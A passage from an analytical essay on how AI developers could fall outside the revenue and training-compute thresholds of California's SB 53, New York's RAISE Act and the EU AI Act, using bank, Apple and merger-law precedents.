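For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a subsidiary that trains the model while the parent pays for the computing, uses the model and covers the subsidiary's debts. But the state AI laws count the whole group's revenue, so a subsidiary that the parent openly controls wouldn't help the developer stay under the size threshold. To do that, the developer would have to find out exactly what the ownership test measures and give up only that, as the banks did with expected loss.

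### Banks that stayed under a line

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the financial crisis, imposed new duties on banks based on their size. At $10 billion in assets, a bank faced stress tests, supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a cap on debit card fees that roughly halved what large banks earned on each purchase. At $50 billion, a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank) faced much closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Congress raised most of the $50 billion thresholds in 2018.

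New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under the $50 billion regulatory threshold for several years, partly by selling loans it could have held. In 2015 it agreed to buy a smaller rival, Astoria Financial, which would have taken it well over the threshold. The two banks abandoned the deal in late 2016, when regulators had still not approved it. After Congress raised the threshold, New York Community grew by acquisition, and by 2023 it had passed $100 billion, where the next set of heavier rules began. In January 2024 it cut its dividend sharply, citing the capital it needed as a bank of that size.

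In 2018 Zions, a Utah bank with more than $60 billion in assets, merged its holding company into the bank beneath it because the supervision rules applied to bank holding companies. It kept the same branches and loans but no longer had a holding company for the rules to cover. Congress had foreseen that banks which took crisis aid might try this, so Zions needed the consent of a federal council. By the time the merger closed, a 2018 law had exempted banks of its size anyway. Some foreign banks reorganised their American holding companies for similar reasons.

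These cases show that some banks were willing to give up growth, or an entire layer of their corporate structure, to stay in a more lightly regulated class. There are too few of them to establish how common such planning was.

AI developers would find it harder than banks to stay just below a threshold. The exemption from the debit fee cap depends on the assets of a bank and its affiliates at the end of the calendar year, and a bank can reduce its assets in the last week of December by selling loans or securities. California's test uses a full year of revenue. A developer heading for $505 million could postpone a $10 million contract from December to January, but that revenue would then count towards the following year. A bank growing by 3% a year can stay below a threshold for a long time, while an AI laboratory whose sales double each year could delay crossing it by twelve months at most.

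*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written while California's bill was pending, warned about such cliff effects. It mainly objected that the revenue test didn't match the law's aim, since a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up builds it. It also noted that large buyers can outsource a regulated activity to small, exempt firms. The state answered that developers with more resources should bear heavier duties. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to critics. A developer earning $300 million therefore escaped the heavier duties through lobbying, without having to restructure.

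### Apple's five app stores

A company can also stay under a threshold by arguing that what looks like one large business is several small ones. Apple tried this under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms connect businesses with customers. The European Commission presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Apple easily exceeded the separate threshold for company size, so the user count for each service mattered most.

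In July 2023 Apple told the Commission that it ran five app stores, one each for iPhones, iPads, Macs, watches and televisions, and that only the iPhone store passed the thresholds. It separated its operating systems by device in the same way. It also presented Safari as three products, for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, as PhoneArena's *How many browsers is Safari?* reported.

The European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) describes Apple's argument that its five app stores were separate. Apple said that people used the stores at different rates and downloaded different kinds of apps from them, and that developers designed their apps for a particular device. It attributed the stores' shared contracts and guidelines to efficiency. Apple also pointed out that the act defines an app as software that runs on an operating system, and took this to suggest that each operating system had its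 own store.

The Commission treated Apple's five app stores as a single service. All five connected developers with people who wanted apps, developers dealt with nearly the same rules and tools on each device, and some of Apple's own publications presented the stores as one service. The Commission also treated Safari as one browser. The act prohibits splitting a service by contractual, commercial, technical or other means to get under the thresholds, so even a more elaborate division might not have worked.

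Apple challenged the app store decision in the EU General Court and lost in July 2026. The judges held that the legal definition of an app store doesn't depend on the device or operating system (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). Apple's evidence described differences between phones, watches and televisions, but people used every store for the same purpose. The judges added that the Commission may weigh all relevant factors when it decides whether several services are one, partly to prevent circumvention. They did not find that Apple had split its stores to evade the law. Apple had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law, according to the court's press release, *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

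Apple had more success with its operating systems, as the European Commission accepted that iPadOS was a separate service from the others. The General Court attributed the different treatment to the definition of an operating system, which refers to the hardware or software that the system controls. After a market investigation, the Commission still designated iPadOS as a gateway in April 2024. It had fewer users than the threshold, but the act also allows designation on qualitative grounds.

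Apple had run separate stores and systems long before the act existed, so this was a dispute over how to count an existing business. It is still useful for reading AI laws, because Apple lost where the law defined a service by its purpose and won where the law tied the definition to hardware. California's law places duties on a "person", and a corporate group can choose how many legal persons it contains.

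### How California counts a group

SB 53's $500 million revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but the duties fall only on the person who trained the model or started its training. Suppose a parent with $40 billion in revenue owns a laboratory with $20 million. The laboratory is a large frontier developer because of its parent's revenue, but the parent is not a frontier developer unless it took part in the training.

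That gap matters in several places in the statute, whose full text AGORA reproduces:

- **Penalties.** The state can fine the laboratory, which may own little, but the statute doesn't make the parent liable.
- **Statements.** Read literally, the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't reach a parent that makes one in its own name.
- **Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. If the group employs its safety staff through the parent, they may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators had already removed contractors from the new protections, according to the Assembly committee.
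- **Use within the group.** The transparency report depends on giving the model to a "third party", and the risk summaries for the state cover "internal use". It is unclear which of these covers a sister company that uses the model. A group might argue that neither does.

A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the parent itself "initiated" the training if its executives approved the run and its money paid for the computing, which would make it a frontier developer in its own right. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes, which makes a narrow reading of any of these terms harder to defend.

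The revenue test counts the gross revenues that a developer and its affiliates "collectively" had. This can be more than their consolidated gross revenue, which *California SB 53* (Acheson and Epstein, 2025) advises companies to check, because consolidated accounts leave out sales within the group. Suppose a laboratory's only income is $300 million in fees from its sister company, which earns $300 million from outside customers. Their consolidated revenue is $300 million, but the simple sum is $600 million, enough to make the laboratory a large developer.

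The revenue also does not have to come from AI. *More on SB 53* cited an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would have the full set of duties from the start.

An affiliate can probably also be a human being. The statute uses "natural person" where only humans are meant, as in its rule about contacting a developer, but uses "person" in its definition of affiliate. An investor who controls both a laboratory and a supermarket chain would therefore make the two companies affiliates, because they are under common control, and the supermarket's sales would count towards the laboratory's size.

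### Control in three ownership structures

Whether a company is an affiliate depends on control, which SB 53 leaves undefined. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, so a court will probably be the first to decide what control means. The court might borrow from the California Corporations Code, which defines control for most purposes as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, and for a few purposes as holding more than 50% of the voting power.

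US bank law gives a much more detailed answer. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, an investor controls a bank if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares or can choose a majority of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control below 25% if the investor has a controlling influence. Since 2020 it has presumed such influence on a sliding scale, in which an investor with more votes may do less business with the company:

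| Investor's share of votes | Share of the company's revenue or expenses, from business with the investor, at which the Federal Reserve presumes control |
|---|---|
| 5% to under 10% | 10% |
| 10% to under 15% | 5% |
| 15% to under 25% | 2% |
| 25% or more | Control regardless of business dealings |

An investor with at least 5% of the votes also faces the presumption if a contract lets it restrict the company's major operating or policy decisions. So does an investor with a third of the total equity, even if most of its shares carry no votes. An investor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

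Invented examples show the difference between the two approaches. In each, the laboratory trains a frontier model in 2027 and has less than $500 million in revenue of its own.

If a technology company with $40 billion in revenue holds 70% of a laboratory's votes, the laboratory is an affiliate under any plausible test and immediately counts as a large frontier developer. Putting a holding company between them changes nothing, because the statute covers control "through one or more intermediaries". The result is the same under bank law. The parent could change the laboratory's status only by giving up control, which would also change its business relationship with its most valuable model.

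Suppose a large company holds 49% of the votes in an AI developer and the founders hold 51%. The investor can appoint two of seven directors, must approve the annual budget and any training run that costs more than $500 million, and has a licence to use every model. The founders have control if control means a majority of votes, and the investor's revenue then doesn't count toward the size threshold. But if control means the power to direct management and policies, the state has a serious argument that the investor has it, since the developer can't start a large training run without the investor's consent.

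The investor would answer that a right to block a decision is different from a right to make it. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, though California's instruction to construe the act liberally weakens that argument. The act's stated aim probably favours the state. The Department of Technology reviews the definition of a large frontier developer with the goal of covering "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory with this investor behind it is well resourced. Approval rights over training seem more likely to amount to control than a licence or a board seat would. But nobody can be confident until a court rules, and until then the laboratory's lawyers can write down a defensible reason for treating it as small.

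Under bank law, the investor would control the laboratory, since its 49% of the votes is far above the 25% threshold. If it cut its votes to 6%, its approval rights alone would still create a presumption of control. So would an arrangement in which the laboratory rented a large part of its computing capacity from the investor. Under that standard, many cloud companies with small stakes in AI laboratories would have trouble denying control.

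If several companies form a joint venture in March 2027 to train a model they will all use, the venture has no 2026 revenue of its own. But if one owner holds 60% of the votes, that owner's 2026 revenue counts, and the venture is large from its first day.

But suppose that five companies hold 20% each, no contract gives any of them the final word, and each has $10 billion in revenue. Under SB 53's wording, none of them obviously controls the venture, so none is an affiliate, and the venture is an ordinary frontier developer for the rest of 2027. If it earns $300 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, it becomes large on 1 January 2029, 22 months after its formation. If the owners use the model themselves and fund the venture by buying shares instead of paying fees, it may never have any revenue, however much it spends on training. Under bank law, each owner with 20% of the votes would be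 presumed to control the venture if its dealings with the venture made up 2% of the venture's revenue or expenses.

Two equal owners of a joint venture are harder to classify because each can block the other and SB 53 has no rule for joint control. A state lawyer would argue that the two companies control the venture by acting together, so each is "a person controlling" it.

Of the three structures, the widely held venture is the clearest gap, because it has no controlling owner and the test is based only on past revenue. But five competitors would have to agree on what to train and when to release it, and none could overrule the others. The slower decisions would probably be a greater burden than publishing a safety framework. Companies that already wanted a shared venture, however, could get the lighter treatment without any added burden.

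### When joining a group brings a laboratory under the law

The affiliate rule can also make a laboratory a large frontier developer when another company buys it. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue is an ordinary frontier developer while it is independent. If a company with $5 billion in revenue buys it on 1 July 2027, the buyer's revenue counts towards the laboratory's size. On the most natural reading, the laboratory becomes large on the day of the sale, because its affiliates on that day had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026. The laboratory could argue that the buyer's 2026 revenue should not count because the two were not yet affiliates that year. Its status would then change on 1 January 2028, giving it six months to release a model without a published framework.

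In February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, the much smaller frontier laboratory that develops the Grok models. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet. All of that revenue now counts towards xAI's size under SB 53, although none of it depends on an AI model, so xAI's own sales no longer affect its classification.

The deal may not have changed whether xAI met the revenue threshold. xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's advertising and subscription sales probably exceeded the threshold. Elon Musk also led both SpaceX and xAI. If he controlled both before the acquisition, they were already affiliates under the common-control test, and SpaceX's revenue counted from the day the law took effect. Under that test, a founder can't keep a laboratory below the threshold by separating it from other companies the founder controls.

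## Dividing training compute among models and companies

The state laws combine the revenue of affiliated companies but have no such rule for training compute. Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person" used, so two companies, related or not, might train one model in stages and each stay below 10^26 operations. A developer can also lower its count without restructuring, for example by training a small model on a large one's outputs or by letting a model do more computing each time it answers a question.

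### How developers count operations

Developers estimate the total, and Mayer Brown (2025) describes two methods from the European Commission's guidance. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the running time. If 25,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that, the cluster performs 10^19 operations a second and takes about 93 days to reach 8 × 10^25 operations.

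The architecture-based method estimates training compute from the model's design. An ordinary language model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 13.3 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 8 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends requiring both estimates because a large gap between them may indicate misreporting.

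The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, and its estimate would still be acceptable.

Laws also differ in which compute they count. The EU act's recitals include everything meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training (the first and usually largest run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The state laws' list doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to have one model write training text and 9 × 10^25 to train another model on it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU act but arguably 9 × 10^25 under the state laws. However, the state statutes introduce their list with "shall include", so it may not be complete.

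Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The state laws don't require developers to file a figure, so a company that estimates its total at 9.5 × 10^25 can conclude that it isn't a frontier developer without telling anyone.

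### One company trains and another continues

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations and licenses the weights to company B, which it doesn't own. B trains the model further with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and releases it. Training the finished model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations in total, slightly more than California's threshold.

California's statute, in the copy that AGORA reproduces, has separate tests for the model and the person. The model's compute total includes the original run and any modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording doesn't require the same developer to have carried out the original run, so on the most natural reading, A's operations count and the finished model is a frontier model.

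But B is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and it used only a quarter of that. Read plainly, the statute doesn't require B to add A's operations to its own. A isn't a frontier developer either, because it used 8 × 10^25 operations and never intended to use more. The result would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, so neither company would owe California a transparency report or an incident report.

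The Attorney General could counter that B "used" all the computing by building on A's work, because the test for the person refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original run. The instruction to construe the act liberally would support this reading. Still, B seems to have the better argument, since it acquired the product of A's computing and did not use the computing itself.

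If A and B are subsidiaries of one parent, the affiliate rule still doesn't combine their operations, because it applies only to revenue. But the parent is more likely to be covered if it planned and paid for both stages, because it then appears to be a person who initiated the training and intended to use the full amount of compute.

New York adopted almost the same definitions but added one for "person", which California's chapter doesn't define. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a person can be a joint venture or any other "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B agreed on the two stages in advance, New York could treat them as one person that used 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The definition probably wouldn't let New York combine A's compute with that of a company that downloaded A's weights from a public website and kept training them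 without any agreement.

A has already used eight times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If A places the model on the EU market, it must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk, whatever B does. The Commission treats later training by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model, so if B is A's contractor, B's operations add to A's total.

The Commission applies a different test when B trains the model on its own account. B becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. B's share is 31%, below the threshold of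 about 2.67 × 10^25, so the presumption doesn't apply and B is probably not a provider. This isn't certain because the Commission judges modifications case by case, its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

The result depends heavily on how much training B adds:

| Operations B adds to A's 8 × 10^25 | Total | B's share of A's compute | Likely position in California | Likely position in the EU |
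|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 12.5% | No frontier model | B not presumed a provider |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 31% | Frontier model, but B's own compute is below the threshold | B not presumed a provider |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 37.5% | Same | B presumed a provider |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 137.5% | B is a frontier developer | B presumed a provider |

B's margin in the second row is smaller than the error the Commission tolerates. If A reported 8 × 10^25 but used 7 × 10^25, B's share would be 36% and the presumption would apply. B also can't calculate its share unless A discloses its total, so it would need a licence clause entitling it to that figure.

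Exceeding a third might not burden B much. Mayer Brown notes that a modifier who becomes a provider has to meet only the obligations relevant to its modification. B would document what it did with its 3 × 10^25 operations, and A would remain responsible for the rest.

Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If three more companies each increase the training compute of the model they receive by just under a third, the total grows from 8 × 10^25 to about 1.9 × 10^26. None of the three would be presumed a provider if each may treat the model it received as the original, and none would itself use close to 10^26.

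*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed a stricter test for American rules. Fine-tuning would count towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one step or several. The figure comes from an earlier study of how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The error varies by about 1% from run to run, so an improvement has to be about 2% before anyone can be confident it is real. Error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes about 14.4% more compute, which the paper rounded up. Under this rule, all of B's operations would count.

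A percentage can still miss important modifications that use little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Their rule also determines only what counts toward a model's total, not whether California's "person" is B, A or both.

Splitting a training run between companies depends more on corporate form than any other way of lowering a compute count does. It requires two legal persons, and the first has to give the second the weights of its most valuable model. This would avoid only a transparency report and a duty to report incidents, so few developers would find it attractive unless they wanted the partnership anyway.

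### Training a small model on a large one's outputs

In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces answers, and a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate them. Because the student learns from these answers instead of from raw text alone, it needs much less computing to become good at the same tasks.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut the training compute needed by up to about ten times. This is an upper estimate, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some of their examples measure the reduction in model size rather than in training compute, and several involve small language models from 2019 and 2020. In the direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. One model took a fiftieth of its teacher's compute, but it didn't necessarily match the teacher's performance.

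A single company could train a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and sell a student distilled from it with 3 × 10^25. The company would still be a frontier developer under California's law because of the teacher, so the duties on incidents would still apply, as would those on internal use if the company were large. It probably wouldn't need a transparency report for the student, a new model below the threshold, unless a court treated the student as a modified version of the teacher.

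A second company that trains a student model on the teacher's answers avoids more regulation, because it has never trained a model above 10^26 operations and so has no duties under the state laws, however capable the student is. It needs only enough access to the teacher to collect answers, not ownership of the teacher or its weights.

European rules probably cover more of this. The EU AI Act doesn't mention distillation, but the European Commission lists it in its guidelines as one way a provider may develop a model, and treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. On that reading, a provider would struggle to keep a large model private and sell its small copy as a separate model with a tiny training run. It is less clear what happens when a different company develops the small model, because the Commission has separate rules for changes made by other actors.

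New York's original law counted models distilled from frontier models as frontier models. The New York State Senate's text of the bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A separate $5 million cost test excluded the cheapest distilled models.

New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that replaced much of the bill with California's wording, and the March 2026 amendments implemented it.

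MultiState gives no separate reason for leaving out distilled models. They were most likely dropped because California's law had no such clause, not because anyone had decided they were safe. There was still a reasonable case against the clause, since a company would have had to judge whether its student model's capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's, which is much harder than estimating a number of operations.

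### Merged and enlarged models

Developers can also combine models after training. Suppose companies B and C each take a copy of A's model, which was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and train it with 1.5 × 10^25 more, B on computer code and C on biology. Each copy then has a total of 9.5 × 10^25 operations. Company D averages the two sets of weights into one model, which takes almost no compute.

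Training the merged model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations if A's run is counted once. Adding the two copies' totals would give 1.9 × 10^26, because it counts A's run twice. California's wording might produce a figure of only about 8 × 10^25, because the only modification D "applies" is the averaging. The model itself would then fall outside the law, which makes the gap wider than in the two-company example. New York could again argue that the companies acted in concert.

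Merging models by averaging their weights usually works only when the models started from the same weights and haven't diverged much since, and the result is unlikely to match a model that one developer trained with the full 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If a single provider merges its own models, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, so splitting the compute this way offers no advantage under the European count.

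A developer can also save compute by enlarging a model, which doesn't require a second company. It adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and continues training, and the larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76%, mostly on models far smaller than today's. The European total probably includes the training before and after the enlargement, and so does California's if the enlargement is a "material modification". The saving remains even when the developer counts every operation. If the technique halves the compute, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes 6 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggested lower thresholds for enlarged models, 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in Europe.

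### Moving effort from training to answering

A model can often give a better answer if it uses more compute when responding, by reasoning at length or by writing many attempts and keeping the best one. None of the laws counts this compute towards training compute, and a developer can increase it without changing its legal structure.

Pistillo and Villalobos take as a baseline the compute that a model of a given size normally uses for an answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline gives about the same performance as 100 times more training compute. Beyond that the gains usually level off, but in mathematics and coding they continue, so that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the baseline replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

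For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the baseline is about 10^11 operations. If the developer raises that to 10^14, the model might perform like one trained with 10^26. Its training compute would still be well below the European threshold and one hundredth of the American one.

Estimates of how far extra computing per answer can replace training come from a few studies and apply best where a computer can check which attempt is right. In a mathematics benchmark, ten times more attempts improved results about as much as five times more training. In a coding benchmark, a thousand times more computing per answer improved results more than a hundred times more training did. This substitution would probably work less well for legal opinions, because it is harder to pick the best of a thousand.

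It can also be expensive, because the developer pays for the extra computing with every answer instead of once. That is a serious obstacle for a service with a billion users, but it matters much less to a company that uses a model for a few valuable tasks, such as its own research. The state laws require large frontier developers to assess the risks of internal use, but this requirement doesn't apply to a company that has only trained models below 10^26.

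In early 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a shift away from pre-training threatened the whole design of frontier AI laws. Reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing gains, while new "reasoning" models improved by using more compute when answering. Thresholds based on pre-training compute would then no longer identify the most capable models.

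Part of this concern is misplaced, because the state laws and the European total both count the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training. A developer that shifts effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning lowers its count only if reinforcement learning is more efficient. The counts do exclude the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, but the European authorities can still classify a model by its capabilities.

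### Training at many sites

A developer can also split one training job across several data centres. This doesn't change the model's compute total, because the laws count every operation that goes into a model, wherever the machines are. Training may be somewhat less efficient, since data moves more slowly between buildings than within one.

Splitting training among data centres could help a company avoid a threshold that applies to each data centre, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Caputo describes the order's reporting requirement for facilities with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, alongside a threshold of 10^26 operations for models. A company could have used two sites, each with a capacity of 6 × 10^19 operations a second, and kept both below the facility threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

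A training run spread across many sites can also be divided among many owners. Suppose 20 companies each contribute 6 × 10^24 operations to a shared run totalling 1.2 × 10^26. If one organisation coordinates the run, it fits the state definition fairly well, because it has initiated the training and intends to use the whole amount. Without a coordinator, California has the same difficulty as with A and B, while New York can treat the 20 companies as a group acting in concert. The arrangement would also weaken the government database of large computing clusters and their owners that Erben and colleagues suggest as a check, since none of the 20 would need a large cluster.

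### Why legislators still count operations

Compute thresholds remain in use despite these objections because few other measures are available so early. A developer must reserve chips and money long before it knows what a model can do. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run that the model will pass a threshold. Developers can test capabilities only once they have a model.

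Outsiders can also check a model's training compute without seeing its design, for instance through the chip supplier's records. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most small companies, universities and hobbyists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that training compute is harder to manipulate than model size or data set size.

According to the same paper, the main weakness of compute thresholds is that they use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations and so stay below a fixed threshold.

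How much it matters that distilled models can escape a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. On that view, the rule doesn't fail when it misses a distilled model that falls short of the current frontier. They suggested raising the European threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos want capable models covered whatever technique produced them, so they would lower the threshold for distilled models tenfold. A legislature worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has more reason to follow Pistillo and Villalobos, because a small distilled model that can give such help is as dangerous as a large one.

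Splitting a run between companies also becomes harder as models grow. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations, and none above 10^26, among those the research group Epoch AI had listed at the end of December 2024. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 16 to 25, so a model that took 10^25 operations in late 2024 would correspond to one of 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 in late 2026, above the American threshold.

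Extrapolating from average growth in training compute, a developer whose run stopped just short of 10^26 in late 2024 would now use about 2 × 10^27. To keep every company below 10^26, the developer would need some 20 companies, each willing to train a twentieth of the model and pass on the weights. The largest developers may have grown faster or slower than the average, but the estimate suggests that the A and B arrangement is useful mainly to developers just above the threshold. Distillation and longer answering, which require no legal restructuring, are likely to remain more practical.

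A company that split its training compute among models or companies would leave some evidence. Erben and colleagues propose comparing each model's test results with its reported compute and investigating any that perform unusually well for their compute. In Europe, the Commission would have some reported figures to start from. California's Attorney General would first have to find out how much compute the developer had used, because the law doesn't require the developer to publish it.

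## Acquisitions, licence-and-hire deals and the sale of model weights

A company can get a frontier model without doing the training by buying the laboratory that trained it, by licensing the laboratory's technology and hiring its staff, or by buying only the weights, a file it can copy and run. Frontier AI laws mostly place duties on whoever trained the model, so the form of the deal can determine who has those duties afterwards.

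Of these deals, buying the laboratory's shares changes its regulatory position the least. The laboratory is still the legal person that trained the model, so it keeps its duties, and its new parent's revenue counts towards its size. If the buyer merges the laboratory into itself, American corporate law generally passes the laboratory's debts and obligations to the surviving company, which would find it hard to argue that it had not inherited the duty to report incidents.

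In a licence-and-hire deal, the laboratory remains a separate company but usually loses its founders and many of its researchers. It still owns the weights, while the buyer gets a licence to the technology and employs the people who could build the next model. Because the laboratory trained the model, it remains a frontier developer under California's law, although it may have few people left to assess the model's risks.

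When a company sells a model's weights, the model passes to a buyer that didn't train it, and the seller, which may be about to close, no longer holds it.

| Transaction | Who trained the model | Who holds it afterwards | Who owes duties under the state laws, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the company | The laboratory | The laboratory, now part of the buyer's group | The laboratory, with the buyer's revenue counted |
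| Licence-and-hire deal | The laboratory | The laboratory, while the buyer may use it under licence | The laboratory; the buyer owes duties for models it trains itself |
| Sale of weights | The seller | The buyer | The seller in name, and perhaps nobody in practice |

### Buying a team without buying the company

Most of the evidence about licence-and-hire deals comes from merger law. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the antitrust agencies and wait 10 to 30 days before closing. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information.

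*When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains why companies don't have to notify US antitrust agencies of licence-and-hire deals under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long held that a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others, is not an asset under the act. The act doesn't cover hiring either, so a company can pay any price for the licence and the staff without filing.

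Large technology companies made six prominent deals of roughly this kind between March 2024 and December 2025. Most of the prices below come from press reports.

| Deal | Date | What the buyer got | Price | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | Almost all the staff and a non-exclusive licence | About $650 million | The UK authority reviewed and cleared it |
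| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | The chief executive, about two thirds of the staff and a licence | About $330 million | The FTC asked Amazon for details |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Both founders, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence | About $2.7 billion | The Justice Department reportedly examined it in 2025 |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | The chief executive, some staff and 49% of the shares, without votes | $14.3 billion | It closed without a merger review |
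| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | The chief executive, some engineers and a non-exclusive licence | $2.4 billion | It closed without a merger review |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | The founder, the president, core engineers and a non-exclusive licence | $20 billion | Senators questioned it |

Unlike the other deals, Meta's involved buying shares in Scale AI, a supplier of training data. It also avoided a filing, because the HSR Act generally exempts purchases of non-voting shares.

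The Nvidia deal was the largest. Groq designs chips for running trained AI models. After the deal it kept operating its cloud service and could still license its technology to others. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal objected in a letter to Nvidia in March 2026 that this freedom was worth much less without the engineers who had been improving the technology. In February they and Senator Ron Wyden had written to the antitrust agencies about the Groq deal and five others.

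By then officials were questioning the structure too. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, discussed it in a January interview, and in March the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, called such deals a "red flag".

The senators suggested that Nvidia might have broken Rule 801.90 of the HSR rules. The rule requires the agencies to disregard any device used to avoid filing and to apply the act to the substance of the transaction. The agencies have used it only occasionally. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought shares in Koppers, an American chemical company, up to just below the $15 million threshold, and bought more through a partnership with two financial institutions. The partnership didn't have to file because no partner held half of it. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares under an agreement made in advance, and in 1992 it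 paid a $760,000 penalty.

Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business was a larger case. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, which left no time to get clearance. Canon therefore paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options over the ordinary shares, while a company created for the deal held the votes. Canon exercised the options in December, after clearance. The agencies argued that Canon had owned the business since March, because the company holding the votes had almost nothing to gain or lose. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty, together less than 0.1% of the price.

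HSF Kramer argues that licence-and-hire deals lack the features that exposed these arrangements, such as a stand-in buyer with no real stake or a transfer of ownership to the true buyer after clearance. Ownership of Groq, for example, does not later pass to Nvidia. The firm accepts one exception, for a licence that is non-exclusive on paper but exclusive in practice because the licensor dissolves after granting it.

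The FTC's staff has proposed a broader test, under which a deal would fail if the benefit behind its structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Nvidia's deal would fail if the company chose a licence mainly to close quickly, but not if it simply wanted the engineers and the right to use their designs. HSF Kramer is probably right that the existing cases don't reach these deals. But all of those cases settled, so they are little guide to what a judge would decide.

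### The UK's decision on Inflection

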